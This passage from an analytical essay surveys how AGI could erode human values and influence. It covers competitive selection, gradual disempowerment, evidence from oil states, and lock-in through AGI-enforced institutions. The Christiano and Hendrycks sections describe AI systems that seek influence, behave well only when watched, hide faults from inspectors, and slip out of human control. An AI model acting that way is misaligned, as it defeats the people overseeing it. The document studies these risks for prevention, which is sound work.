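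Digital minds could remove the biological limit as well. Bostrom thinks their population might double within days. At one doubling a week, one mind would become about 4.5 quadrillion in a year, and no economy could grow fast enough to keep them all prosperous. Without limits on copying, average income would fall until minds could barely afford to copy themselves. A law against unlimited copying would prevent this if someone could enforce it everywhere.

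He also considers the hope that art and play might survive as a way of showing off, as a peacock's tail shows off the bird's health. He can't rule this out but does not rely on it. Bostrom does not predict that either scenario will happen. He argues that if competition by default leads somewhere terrible, humanity can escape only by controlling its own evolution, and that this would require a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level.

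Hanson calls the present the "dream time", a period when human impulses poorly suited to reproduction have an enormous effect on the future. As Tomasik (2013) explains in *The Future of Darwinism*, this period may end when civilisation reaches the limits of its resources. The years before then would be a rare chance to choose the future's course, and wasting them could be a serious loss. But delaying AGI from 2027 to 2045 adds less than one human generation, which gives selection on human births little time to act. Selection among companies, armies and ideas can act faster, and selection among digital minds might be the fastest of all once they exist.

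The most widely read version of the argument is *Meditations on Moloch*, an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014). Alexander describes coordination failures among competitors, which he calls multipolar traps. One competitor gains an edge by sacrificing something of value, and the others make the same sacrifice to keep up. They end up in the same relative positions as before, but the value is gone. Alexander takes the name Moloch from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and uses the demon to emphasise that nobody is in charge. He suggests that Las Vegas exists because of a known weakness in how people respond to rewards, since no one trying to improve human life would have designed it.

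Traps like these have not destroyed everything people value, and Alexander attributes this to restraints such as spare resources, physical limits and coordination. An employer can't make people work all night for a month because they would collapse. Alexander fears that technology will weaken these restraints. Software that never sleeps would remove the physical limit on working hours, and a growing population could use up the spare resources.

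*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to Alexander, objects that he appears to assume completely selfish behaviour, and that reducing the selfishness from 100% to 95% would change the outcome. This is a good reason to doubt that every such trap is inescapable, because a few people who refuse to cheat, or who punish cheats even when doing so harms them, can sometimes hold an agreement together. But the reply takes the 5% as given, whereas Hanson and Bostrom ask whether it would last. Selfishness could rise if generous competitors grow more slowly, but generosity could persist or even spread if it helps groups work together and win.

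### What could stop it

Assadi concedes that the modern world looks less ruthlessly competitive than these arguments suggest. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer and cheap energy would help them compete. He offers two reasons why the freedom to make such choices might be temporary. Growth in income per person must eventually stop if a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, and rapid technical change may currently prevent any one set of institutions from winning everywhere.

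He identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. The first is a world government, which could ban practices that bring an advantage but that nobody wants. No state has ever ruled the whole world, but people have formed larger and larger political units over time, from bands of hunter-gatherers to empires and superpowers, and the trend might end in a single state. A world government would also have to last, and even a million years would be a small part of the time Earth can support life.

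Countries might create such a government voluntarily, by giving existing international bodies the power to use force. Or one country might conquer the rest after an uneven burst of growth. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to perhaps 95%. That estimate is somewhat high, since a country with 15% that outgrew the rest of the world by the same factor as Britain did would reach about 76%. Conquest would also depend on more than economic size. North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output but much more than a twentieth of its influence, because it has nuclear weapons and artillery aimed at Seoul.

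The second condition is strong multilateral coordination, in which independent parties restrain themselves without a common ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered places. They drew lots for a starting place and moved along by one each day, so everybody got a turn at the good spots. The fishers watched one another and needed no outside police. It is much less clear that great powers could do something similar with AI, because each may be unable to see what the others are doing.

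The third condition is a strong defensive advantage. A community that nobody can attack can ignore its competitors and live as it likes, even if it grows more slowly. The sea protected hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands in this way for thousands of years, until farming societies had ships that could reach them. Space might eventually protect whole civilisations, since its expansion will cut groups of galaxies off from one another in tens of billions of years, but those civilisations would have to survive the competition until then.

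AGI could make some of these conditions easier to meet. AGI systems could store their goals exactly, check copies for errors and restore an earlier version if the goals drifted. If a group of people chose those goals and put the systems in charge, Assadi would count this as humanity choosing its future, although most people might have had no part in the choice. Later AGI would postpone both this opportunity and competition between digital minds, so we can't infer from the date of AGI alone how long selection will act on values.

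### A lower bound on the risk

Assadi turns the three conditions into a calculation. If an evolutionary future is certain whenever all three are absent, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

He leaves readers to supply the probabilities and offers no estimate of his own. The figures below are only illustrations.

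| No world government | No strong coordination, given that | No defensive advantage, given both | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

If the three probabilities are equal, each must be below about 0.37 to bring the bound under 5%. Assadi concludes that dismissing the risk requires highly confident beliefs about the future. The confidence required is a little lower than that. Someone who gives each safeguard a 64% chance of appearing, even if the earlier ones have failed, can put the bound below 5% without being very confident about any one of them.

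This is harder than it sounds, however, because of the words "even if the earlier ones have failed." Whatever stopped countries from forming a world government, such as deep mistrust, would probably hinder voluntary agreements too. If someone sets the first probability at 0.36 but raises the other two to 0.6 because failures tend to go together, the bound rises from under 5% to 13%.

The calculation also assumes that competition must prevail if all three safeguards are absent. If it would prevail in only half of such worlds, the first row of the table supports a probability of 17% instead of 34%. Competition could fail to prevail because rivals happen to value the same things, or because the winning traits are ones that most people would have chosen. The calculation also errs in the other direction, because an evolutionary future could happen even where one of the safeguards appeared. For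 example, a world government might still permit the harmful practices, or might break up later.

Extinction or a takeover by uncontrolled AI could come first. Assadi handles this by multiplying the result by the chance that neither happens. If that chance were 80%, the 34% in the table would fall to about 27%.

The formula doesn't include dates, so it is of limited use for questions about timing. A treaty in 2040 and a treaty in 2140 both count as strong coordination if they stop an evolutionary future. But if competition is changing people's values in the meantime, the later treaty may protect quite different values. More time makes it more likely that a safeguard will appear at some point, but there may be less left for it to protect.

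### Whether anyone could use the safeguards

A risk can be large and still be hard to reduce. Assadi measures the tractability of value erosion by how much the best reasonably achievable effort would lower its probability. If the probability were 34% without that effort and 33% with it, the problem would be serious but hardly tractable. He suspects that the reduction is small compared with what people could achieve against more acute dangers. Value erosion is most likely if leaders have little power to shape history, and in that case their attempts to prevent it will probably fail.

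The better Dafoe's theory explains the past, the more reason there is to worry about the future, but the less reason to expect that a well-meaning government can do much about it. The exception is a change in the conditions of competition, such as a law that binds every company or a defence that makes conquest impossible. One such change could matter more than many separate acts of restraint, because rivals would no longer profit from undoing that restraint.

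A world government is the most obvious safeguard, but it is also dangerous. Assadi cites the economist Bryan Caplan's warning that a worldwide totalitarian state could be unusually stable, since its rulers would face no comparison with freer or richer neighbours and could stagnate without falling behind. Hanson fears that even a benign world government would decay without competition, as old companies and legal systems often do. For these reasons, Assadi thinks promoting coordination between independent states may be more promising.

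### Patient competitors

Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano, researchers who write about the long-run effects of AI, dispute the idea that competition must remove everything except the will to compete. A patient actor can gather resources now as aggressively as anyone, then use them later for what it values. Someone who wants a universe full of happy people has as much reason to gain power first as someone who wants a universe full of copies of himself. If both understand this, competition favours neither.

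Shulman made the argument about space in 2012. He imagines two civilisations that start to expand at about the same time. The first wants to create rich and happy lives, and the second wants only to expand. Both send out machines that build more machines at each star. The first civilisation's machines also have to carry instructions for what to do after the expansion, but these take up very little room. If the instructions slowed the machines by one part in a trillion, the first civilisation would be only a hundredth of a light year behind after ten billion light years of travel, which is less than the difference a collision with a meteorite could make.

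Shulman's argument depends on the competition having an end. Because the universe is expanding, only a limited number of galaxies are within reach, so a tiny handicap has no time to grow into a large one. In an endless universe, even the smallest handicap would eventually decide the outcome. Hanson accepted the basic point but replied that the strategy takes a great deal of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming patience into a machine is a different problem from finding a patient human.

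Christiano's version, from 2013, covers competition in general. He argues that evolution has favoured selfish and short-sighted creatures because animals mostly follow immediate drives and cannot pass on their aims accurately. Human parents and founders have the same difficulty, since their children and successors have their own aims. If machines could pass on goals exactly and plan far ahead, selection would favour patience rather than particular goals.

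Investment shows how strong that effect could be. Suppose patient investors own 10% of all wealth and grow it by 4% a year, while everyone else spends more and grows theirs by 2% (these figures are invented). The patient group would own about 44% of all wealth after a century and 84% after two. This gain comes entirely from their patience, so it would be the same whether they were saving for a hospital or a private army.

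Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, finds it plausible that altruism will survive in this way but expects it to remain a minority value. Companies and states already plan strategically for power, and he doubts that caring about the world a million years from now gives anyone much of an advantage over them. Rich egoists can invest in AGI companies and try to influence what those companies' systems value. They might also become as patient as any altruist if they expected to live for billions of years.

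Tomasik adds that much of today's kindness may come from emotions that are by-products of evolution, and selection could remove these even if a few calculating altruists survived. He expects cooperation between powerful parties to continue because both sides gain from it, but he considers concern for animals and others who can offer nothing in return less secure. He is wary of his own reasoning because convincing theoretical arguments are easy to construct for either conclusion. As a starting guess, he expects the future balance between egoists and altruists to resemble the balance among powerful people today.

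*Should we expect the future to be good* examines Christiano's premises separately and raises a similar doubt. The people who care most about the future might not share our values, and even if people who do share them gained most of the influence, they could still fail to make things go well. The paper concludes that nobody has a principled way to put a precise probability on a good outcome.

The patient strategy also works much better for some values than for others. A civilisation can postpone creating happy people until the race is over, because it can store the plan in the meantime. But postponing other things can mean giving them up. A language may be lost if nobody speaks it for two hundred years, and if a country abolishes free elections to win an arms race, its new rulers may not want to restore them.

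The strategy is poorly suited to a long wait for AGI, because human organisations would have to carry it out and few keep their purpose for decades. Those that seek power must also recruit people who are good at acquiring it, and these people may come to value power more than the cause. Machines with stable goals might avoid these problems, but someone would first have to build them and give them goals worth keeping.

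## The case that a slow transition erodes human influence

Even if developers learn to give every AI system exactly the goals they intend, people could lose influence because companies, armies and governments no longer need them. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors make this argument in "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025). They think AI could permanently disempower humanity without a sudden jump in its abilities and without plotting against its makers.

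The paper starts with why large institutions serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people control them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. Another is that institutions depend on human work and thought. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, a company needs staff, and a newspaper needs writers and readers. If an institution treats these people badly enough, they can strike, emigrate, refuse to fight or stop reading, which gives the institution a reason not to ignore them. The paper points out that this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen institutions operate without it.

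If AI does the same work better or more cheaply, a strike or a refusal to fight does little harm to an institution. People also lose some deliberate control, because those who earn less have less to spend, and voters find it harder to judge decisions that machines make quickly and in large numbers. Losses of influence in one area then spread to others. For example, companies that no longer depend on workers can use their wealth to influence lawmakers, and the new laws can make them richer.

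*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the decline begins in culture, because culture shapes the values people use to govern the economy and the state. If AI-generated films, news and companionship changed those values, voters might stop wanting the laws that protect them. The paper also claims that social media recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections, but this is disputed, and the only work it cites, from 2014, is weak support.

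According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way of ever regaining it. Dependence on AI is not enough, because people can keep control of something they depend on. For example, a city depends completely on its water company but can still dismiss the managers. People could meet both conditions even while numerous and prosperous.

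### A state that stops living on wages

Suppose a democracy gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages and on what workers buy, and 20% from taxes on company profits. Companies then replace workers with AI, first in offices and later in factories, until those shares are reversed. The table shows how this changes the government's finances. The figures are invented, and the last row counts only taxes on workers.

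| Effect on revenue | Workers supply 80 of 100 units | Workers supply 20 of 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| Wages rise by 2% | +1.6 | +0.4 |
| Company profits rise by 2% | +0.4 | +1.6 |
| Everyone strikes for a month | −6.7 | −1.7 |

At the start, a training scheme that costs 1 unit and raises wages by 2% pays for itself, so even a minister who cares nothing for workers has a reason to support it. After the change, the same scheme loses money, while a data centre that raises profits by 2% is now well worth its cost. The minister's incentives have shifted even though ministers care no less about workers than before and no machine has disobeyed anyone.

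The change then spreads beyond the budget. An AI company's threat to move abroad now worries the finance ministry more than a union's threat to strike. The ministry uses the same company's software to draft the budget, and the officials who could draft it without the software retire. Voters get much of their news from the company's assistants. If the police and army also automate, the government no longer has to worry that soldiers will refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

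Human influence could erode even while elections continue. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar hypothetical decline over thirty years, which ends with elected representatives merely approving recommendations from algorithms that voters can't understand. The scenario illustrates the mechanism but doesn't establish how likely it is.

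If AI made this country's economy ten times larger, the government could afford to pay everyone a generous income. But employers pay wages because they need the work, whereas this income would last only as long as voters could insist on it or the people in charge were willing to provide it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a harsher scenario in which displaced workers can't afford to meet their basic needs. A guaranteed income would prevent that, but it would not by itself stop people from losing political influence.

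*Position* (2026) recommends that governments tax AI by the token, the unit of text a language model processes, and pass the tax early, before they lose their reasons to look after citizens. A token tax would raise money as wages disappeared, but it would also make the state depend more on AI companies, which is the problem the paper warns about. To protect citizens' influence as well as their incomes, the law would have to give them a claim on the money and make that claim hard for later governments to remove.

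### Whether a longer transition makes it worse

In this example, each employer who replaces staff saves money, and each ministry that buys better software provides better services. Nobody has to seize power, so a government that watched only for AI systems that rebel would see nothing wrong.

A longer transition gives these small changes more time to accumulate. More officials retire without training successors, and more hospitals and courts close the offices that could run without AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* adds that emergencies distract governments from slow problems. When an industry collapses, ministers rush to provide relief, but the gradual decline in people's economic importance never becomes urgent enough for them to act.

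Whether the extra years do harm depends on why the transition is slow. If companies are slow to adopt AI, people keep their jobs and bargaining power for longer, and they may lose no more influence in twenty years than they would have lost in five years of faster adoption. A long transition is more worrying if AI can already replace most workers and rivals are still competing, because anyone who keeps human staff falls behind.

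"Gradual" may also mean only a few years. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, notes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that disempowerment is gradual only compared with the usual story of a sudden takeover. He calls it a "Phase 2" problem because humanity would face it after aligning AI and preventing catastrophic misuse. If Phase 2 were short, skills and institutions would have less time to decay, but people would also have less time to notice the decay.

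### Selection among AI systems

Kulveit and his co-authors mostly explain how institutions would change, while Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, focuses more on how AI systems would change. In "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (2023), he argues that AI systems will meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: many developers will build systems that behave differently from one another, new systems will resemble older ones because developers reuse designs and data, and some systems will spread more than others.

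The systems can multiply without copying themselves, because a company that likes its sales program can buy another thousand copies.

Hendrycks expects selection to favour selfishness in the biologist's sense, meaning traits that help a system spread and leave others worse off. A program that makes itself hard to replace, or hides its faults from inspectors, may outlast a competitor that does neither. Animals often help their relatives and others who return the favour, but Hendrycks doubts that either kind of help would protect humans. AI systems would have more in common with one another than with humans, and people who are no longer useful to them would have little to offer in return.

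As with companies, the traits that selection favors depend on the environment. Dogs became tame because people preferred tame animals and controlled which ones bred. If customers and regulators keep the same control over AI, selection could make it more helpful and honest. Hendrycks's pessimism therefore depends on the claim that competition will push buyers to choose the most effective system even if a safer one is available. If he is right, aligning the first generation of AI systems is not enough, because later generations may drift away from the original goals.

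### Influence-seeking systems and automated companies

In "What Failure Looks Like" (2019), Paul Christiano describes two ways AI could go wrong. In the first, people use AI to pursue whatever they can easily measure, such as fewer reported crimes, and gradually lose the ability to pursue what they actually want, such as less crime. In the second, AI systems seek influence. Training searches through a huge number of possible programs and keeps those that score well. Some of these programs may seek influence, and scoring well helps them gain it because high-scoring programs get put to use. Tests can't easily distinguish them from helpful programs, since both behave well when watched.

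As companies, police forces and armies come to rely on these systems, removing them becomes harder. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster causes some of them to fail or to pursue their own goals. Other systems react badly, and the failures spread. After losing influence slowly, people suddenly lose control and cannot recover it. Christiano's story requires AI with goals its makers did not intend, so reliable alignment would prevent it, but might not prevent the decline that Kulveit and his co-authors describe.

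In "What Multipolar Failure Looks Like" (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines companies in a "multipolar" world, where many powerful actors compete. The companies automate their management, because automated managers negotiate faster, and then trade more and more with other automated companies. They form what Critch calls a "production web", which mines, builds and sells largely for its own members. People benefit at first, but they can't follow the web's business well enough to tell whether it still serves them. By the time they are sure it is using up things they need to live, such as farmland and drinking water, they depend on it too much to shut it down.

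Critch calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, because it would lead to much the same result whichever companies took part. If one chief executive refused to automate, a competitor would take the company's customers. This resembles Dafoe's theory of economic and military competition, but Critch applies it to a world in which machines make most decisions. He argues that inspecting AI systems one at a time could miss the danger, because each might be doing what its owner asked.

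Keeping a person in every team may not preserve human influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, considers teams of people and AI whose work departs from the values of people working alone. If those teams are more efficient, they could displace teams without AI. The people would keep their jobs, but a growing share of important work would no longer reflect human values.

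### Evidence from oil-rich states

No state runs on AI yet, but some governments already get most of their money from something other than their citizens' work. Political scientists call a country a *rentier state* if its government is funded largely by payments from abroad, usually for oil. *Position* compares states that run on AI to rentier states, and claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent a great deal of oil money on public jobs, subsidies and health care. A government that doesn't need its people may still find it convenient to keep them content. Researchers have mostly tested a different claim, that oil makes governments less accountable.

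The political scientist Michael Ross tested this idea in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He compared each country's democracy score, from 0 to 10, with its fuel exports five years earlier as a share of its economy. He also allowed for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), the earlier democracy score and the year. Countries that exported more fuel were less democratic. On his main estimate, a country with fuel exports worth 46% of its economy, as in Kuwait, would score about 1.6 points lower than an otherwise similar country with none. Doubling income per person would raise the score by about 0.6 points. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect to oil.

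Ross considers three possible explanations for why oil wealth hinders democracy. Oil money lets governments keep taxes low, reward supporters and stop independent groups from forming, so fewer people demand a say. It also pays for police and soldiers. Growth based on oil may not create the educated, specialised workforce that bargains with rulers elsewhere. AI could have similar effects, and might even take bargaining power away from a workforce that already has it.

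But countries with oil may differ from other countries in unmeasured ways. A common remedy is *fixed effects*, which compare each country with its own past and so remove any difference that stays constant. Ross reports in a footnote that when he did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They used data going back to 1800 to examine how democracy changed within each country as its resource income rose and fell. Of 53 countries that relied on natural resources, only eight showed the pattern that Ross's theory predicts. In 19, higher resource income was associated with more democracy, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. Haber and Menaldo concluded that there was no general resource curse.

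*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and concluded that the answer depends on the period. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Governments then nationalised the industry or renegotiated their contracts, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. The difference remained when Andersen and Ross used fixed effects.

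They also criticise Haber and Menaldo for comparing oil states mainly with their own past. Many oil states did become more democratic after the 1970s, but states without oil democratised much more, so looking only at oil states can hide oil's effect.

The effect is modest and its size is uncertain. When Andersen and Ross assumed that the change came in 1980, a large rise in oil income lowered a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years. When they assumed 1984, the drop was 4.7 points. Their finding that it mattered who collected the money may be more useful for AI. If private AI companies keep most of their profits, as foreign oil companies once did, governments may depend on workers' taxes for longer, although the companies could become very powerful.

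Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, doubt that a general resource curse exists even after 1980. They argue that it is overwhelmingly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that the evidence for it disappears once they correct for survivorship bias among the small states there. In the same period, Latin American oil producers became democratic, and democracy replaced long-standing dictatorships in Indonesia and Mexico. Ross (2013), however, finds robust evidence in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer.

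This does not show that rich democracies would stop serving their citizens. Andersen and Ross note that, in other studies, oil income helps autocracies survive but has no average effect on democracies. Norway relies heavily on oil exports and remains democratic. The comparison therefore moderately supports the fear that AI will entrench existing dictators, but gives little support to the fear that it will undo established democracies.

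The comparison with oil states may understate the danger in one respect, because oil states still need people. The Shah of Iran had oil money and a large army, but strikes, including by oil workers, helped overthrow him in 1979. If machines had run the oil fields and replaced the soldiers, he might have stayed in power.

### Whether people could stop it

Aligned AI might be good protection against gradual disempowerment. People could ask an honest assistant which laws threaten their influence, and let it bargain on their behalf. One of the paper's authors, in a comment on Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, replies that even perfectly loyal representatives might fail when many parties have to act together. If several small states in an arms race each had an AGI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate an end to it. But they might also compete to be the first to make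 an irreversible threat, or a weaker state might reject a complicated deal because it expects to lose power under it later. The author is unsure, and says it depends on whether collective problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter together.

The objection also assumes that the loyal AI works for ordinary people. Kulveit and his co-authors expect companies and governments to build and run most AI systems. A system loyal to a company may serve it even where the company's interests differ from those of its customers or staff.

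Another objection comes from a commenter on the forum LessWrong, who asks in a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* how shareholders would lose their purchasing power. People who own AI companies are entitled to the profits no matter who does the work, and they can use those profits to get what they want. One reply is that property rights depend on courts and police, which would also rely on AI, and that owners might approve plans they can't understand. But this doesn't explain why an obedient AI would stop paying its owners. The objection is a good reason to doubt that all humans would lose control.

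The prospect of owners keeping control of their companies is much less reassuring for people who own little. Someone who has no shares and loses a job to AI gets none of the company's profits unless the law provides for it. A few thousand human owners could keep control of the economy while everyone else lost influence. Wider ownership, for example through a public fund that held shares for every citizen, would help prevent this, but voters would need to secure it while they still had enough influence to demand it.

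The same commenter asks why politicians could not win elections by opposing an economy that let people starve to serve machines. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a broader version of this objection. He argues that Kulveit and his co-authors include feedback that speeds up the loss of influence but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as protest, organised opposition and changes in public attitudes, so in their account society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful resistance. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

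Jedlička does not expect resistance to be orderly. He thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives, and that some trends could reverse while others speed up. That makes a smooth decline in human influence less likely, but people could come out of the upheaval with either more influence or less.

Voters will probably resist if they are starving, but they could lose influence long before then. In the tax example, a general strike loses three quarters of its effect on revenue even if every citizen is getting richer. Voters can act most easily at the beginning, when they have the least reason to be alarmed. A country that restricts AI on its own may also fear falling behind its rivals. A twenty-year transition would contain four or five national elections in most democracies, and a five-year transition one or two. The later elections would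 help only if the winners could still make AI companies and automated ministries do what voters asked for.

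## The case that outcomes may be fixed early

If the winners of one election could build an army, a police force and a civil service that would enforce their constitution forever, later elections would matter much less. Past rulers couldn't do this because they depended on people, who grow old, change their minds and sometimes rebel. AGI might end that dependence. Open competition could then stop soon after AGI arrives, and the very long run would depend on who held power at that moment and what they valued.

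In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI will make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. They make no firm claim about whether anyone will build such institutions. They define lock-in as a large drop in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. This is broader than the usual definition because it includes cases where a ruler could easily change the laws but never will.

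### Keeping values fixed

A text preserves only part of what its writers thought. The Bible has influenced billions of people, but nobody can ask its writers about a technology they never imagined. A digital mind could answer such questions. The founders of a state could spend years discussing their constitution and its hardest cases with an AGI system, then store the system. When a new dispute arose, officials could start a fresh copy and ask it for a ruling. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

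Unlike human officials, the stored system would not age, but it would have to stay exact. Digital error correction makes this possible. The simplest method is to keep several copies of each digit and use the majority value. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%. This method fails if one event damages all the copies, as an earthquake under a data centre might, so the institution would have to keep copies in many places.

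A system that governs a changing world has to learn, and learning could change its goals and behaviour even if the original is stored exactly. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest several precautions. The institution could use a fresh copy for each important decision, or give several copies the facts in different orders and compare their conclusions. It could often reset working systems to an earlier, tested state, and have less experienced systems check the others. If some argument kept confusing the copies, the institution could forbid anyone to pursue it. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy or all progress.

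The founders would first have to give the system the right goals, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. Finnveden and his co-authors think solving an easier version of this problem would be enough. The system would need only human-level ability and values close to the founders' own. It could also be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban faster rivals. If the founders failed even at this, the authors expect AI systems with unintended goals to take control, so failure would probably not bring back ordinary politics.

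### Enforcement and defence

Suppose one institution has too much military and economic power for anyone to challenge. Loyal AGI systems command its army, run its power stations and make its spare parts, so a strike or a mutiny cannot bring it down. It could also assign an AGI to watch each person constantly. In 2022, renting about as much computing power as a human brain uses cost roughly $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year for each person watched. If the price fell sixfold each decade, the low end of the historical range, it would be about $2,400 a year after two decades.

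Finnveden and his co-authors expect that much less surveillance would be enough. The institution would mainly need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival army or leaving to found a colony beyond its reach. Natural disasters would threaten it less than they threaten us. Dust from an asteroid impact could block the sun for years and kill crops, but machines could run on nuclear power.

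### Other routes to lasting influence

MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes ways that decisions this century could have lasting effects, several of which do not require a world ruler. Two countries could jointly build AGI systems to enforce a treaty between them. Leaders could live indefinitely or copy themselves. If Stalin had been able to copy himself, every Politburo member and soldier could have been a copy of him.

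People could also fix the values of others, or their own. MacAskill expects that most future minds will be AI systems and that their designers will choose what those systems want. Someone who can edit their own mind might make their faith or party loyalty immune to evidence, perhaps because their friends expect it.

Settling space could also fix outcomes early. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, their first owners can keep them indefinitely. A rule of "finders keepers" would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. Settlement could begin soon after superintelligence. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's energy could send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the galaxies beyond it.

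He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in the future's value, mostly through events other than extinction or an AI takeover. That would still leave a lot of uncertainty, since a standard deviation of 10 units today would fall only to about 8. The estimate doesn't measure how easily people can steer the outcome, because an accident that decides who rules the world can remove as much variance as a deliberate choice.

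### How long an early effect lasts

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney models how later events can undo the effect of an early one. Suppose someone puts the world into a state it would not otherwise have been in. The effect lasts until a "nullifying event", after which the world's state no longer depends on what they did. If these events happen at a constant annual rate r, the chance that the effect survives for T years is exp(−rT).

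| Annual rate of cancellation | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.005% | Practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Lock-in makes a lasting difference only if the alternative would also have been stable. An effect can end because the new state collapses, or because the same state would have come about anyway. Suppose a democracy, rather than a dictatorship, wins the race to AGI and has only a 0.01% chance a year of becoming a dictatorship. If the dictatorship would have had a 1% chance a year of becoming a democracy, the rates add up to 1.01%, and the chance that the victory still matters after a century is only 36%.

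The results depend heavily on r. Tarsney compares spending $1 million on public health with spending it on preventing human extinction. Under his cautious assumptions, preventing extinction does more expected good if humanity settles space and r is below about 0.0135% a year. If humanity stays on Earth, r must be below about one in 80 million a year. More generous assumptions about what the money achieves and how much value a future civilisation creates raise the Earth-only threshold to about 0.6% a year. When he allows for uncertainty, preventing extinction does more expected good, but this result may depend on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

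Uncertainty about r also makes long-lasting effects more likely than the average rate suggests. Suppose r is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. At the average rate of about 0.5%, an effect would have less than a 1% chance of surviving a thousand years. The correct chance is the average of the survival chances at the two rates, which is about 45%, and nearly all of it comes from the lower rate. So even a modest chance that AGI makes institutions extremely stable can account for most of the expected influence on the distant future.

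Tarsney keeps r constant partly for simplicity. He accepts that extinction risk may fall over time, but notes that new dangers may replace old ones, since hardly anyone a century ago could have imagined the risks that worry people most today. He also suspects that r is higher for reforms of institutions and values than for preventing extinction, because people can undo a reform, or achieve it later if it fails at first. If MacAskill is right, AGI could remove much of this difference by making some reforms almost impossible to undo.

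MacAskill adds that rulers need not have permanent control at the start. A government that is secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". But the government can last forever only if its risk of losing power also falls from one period to the next. If the risk stays at 10% per period, its chance of surviving the first ten periods, or about 10,000 years, is 35%, and its chance of lasting forever is zero. If the risk halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, its chance of lasting forever is about 81%.

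### What the timing of lock-in changes

An early lock-in favours people who already have influence. Suppose that events cancel the effect of a political reform at a rate of 5% a year before lock-in and 0.01% a year afterwards (both figures are invented). If lock-in comes after one year, the reform has a 95% chance of lasting until then and an 86% chance of lasting a thousand years beyond it. If lock-in comes after nineteen years, the longer wait lowers these chances to 39% and 35%.

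Much older decisions could become permanent in the same way. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may turn out to have shaped the very long run. Their constitution has helped liberal values survive for more than two centuries. If the United States develops superintelligence first, AGI systems might enforce a version of those values indefinitely.

But early lock-in might not be easy to steer. A country could win because one of its laboratories made a lucky discovery six months before anyone else. The few people who chose the goals of its AGI systems would then have enormous influence, while everybody else might have almost none.

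Competition between AGI systems would hardly have begun if one country became dominant within months of AGI's arrival. But if rivals stayed evenly matched for two centuries, competition might already have determined which contenders remained and changed their values, as in Assadi's second route to an evolutionary future. Lock-in would then preserve the results of that selection. If people had already lost most of their influence over companies and governments, lock-in could also make that loss permanent.

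Waiting may not keep the future open indefinitely. Finnveden and his co-authors point out that if the world has a fixed chance each year of entering a lasting stable state, it will eventually enter one. At 1% a year, the chance of this happening is 63% within a century and almost 100% within a thousand years. The yearly chance might fall, but they argue that if it became permanently tiny, something about the world must already have stabilised. If they are right, delay would mostly change who was in power when the world stabilised and what those people valued.

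### Whether lock-in would work

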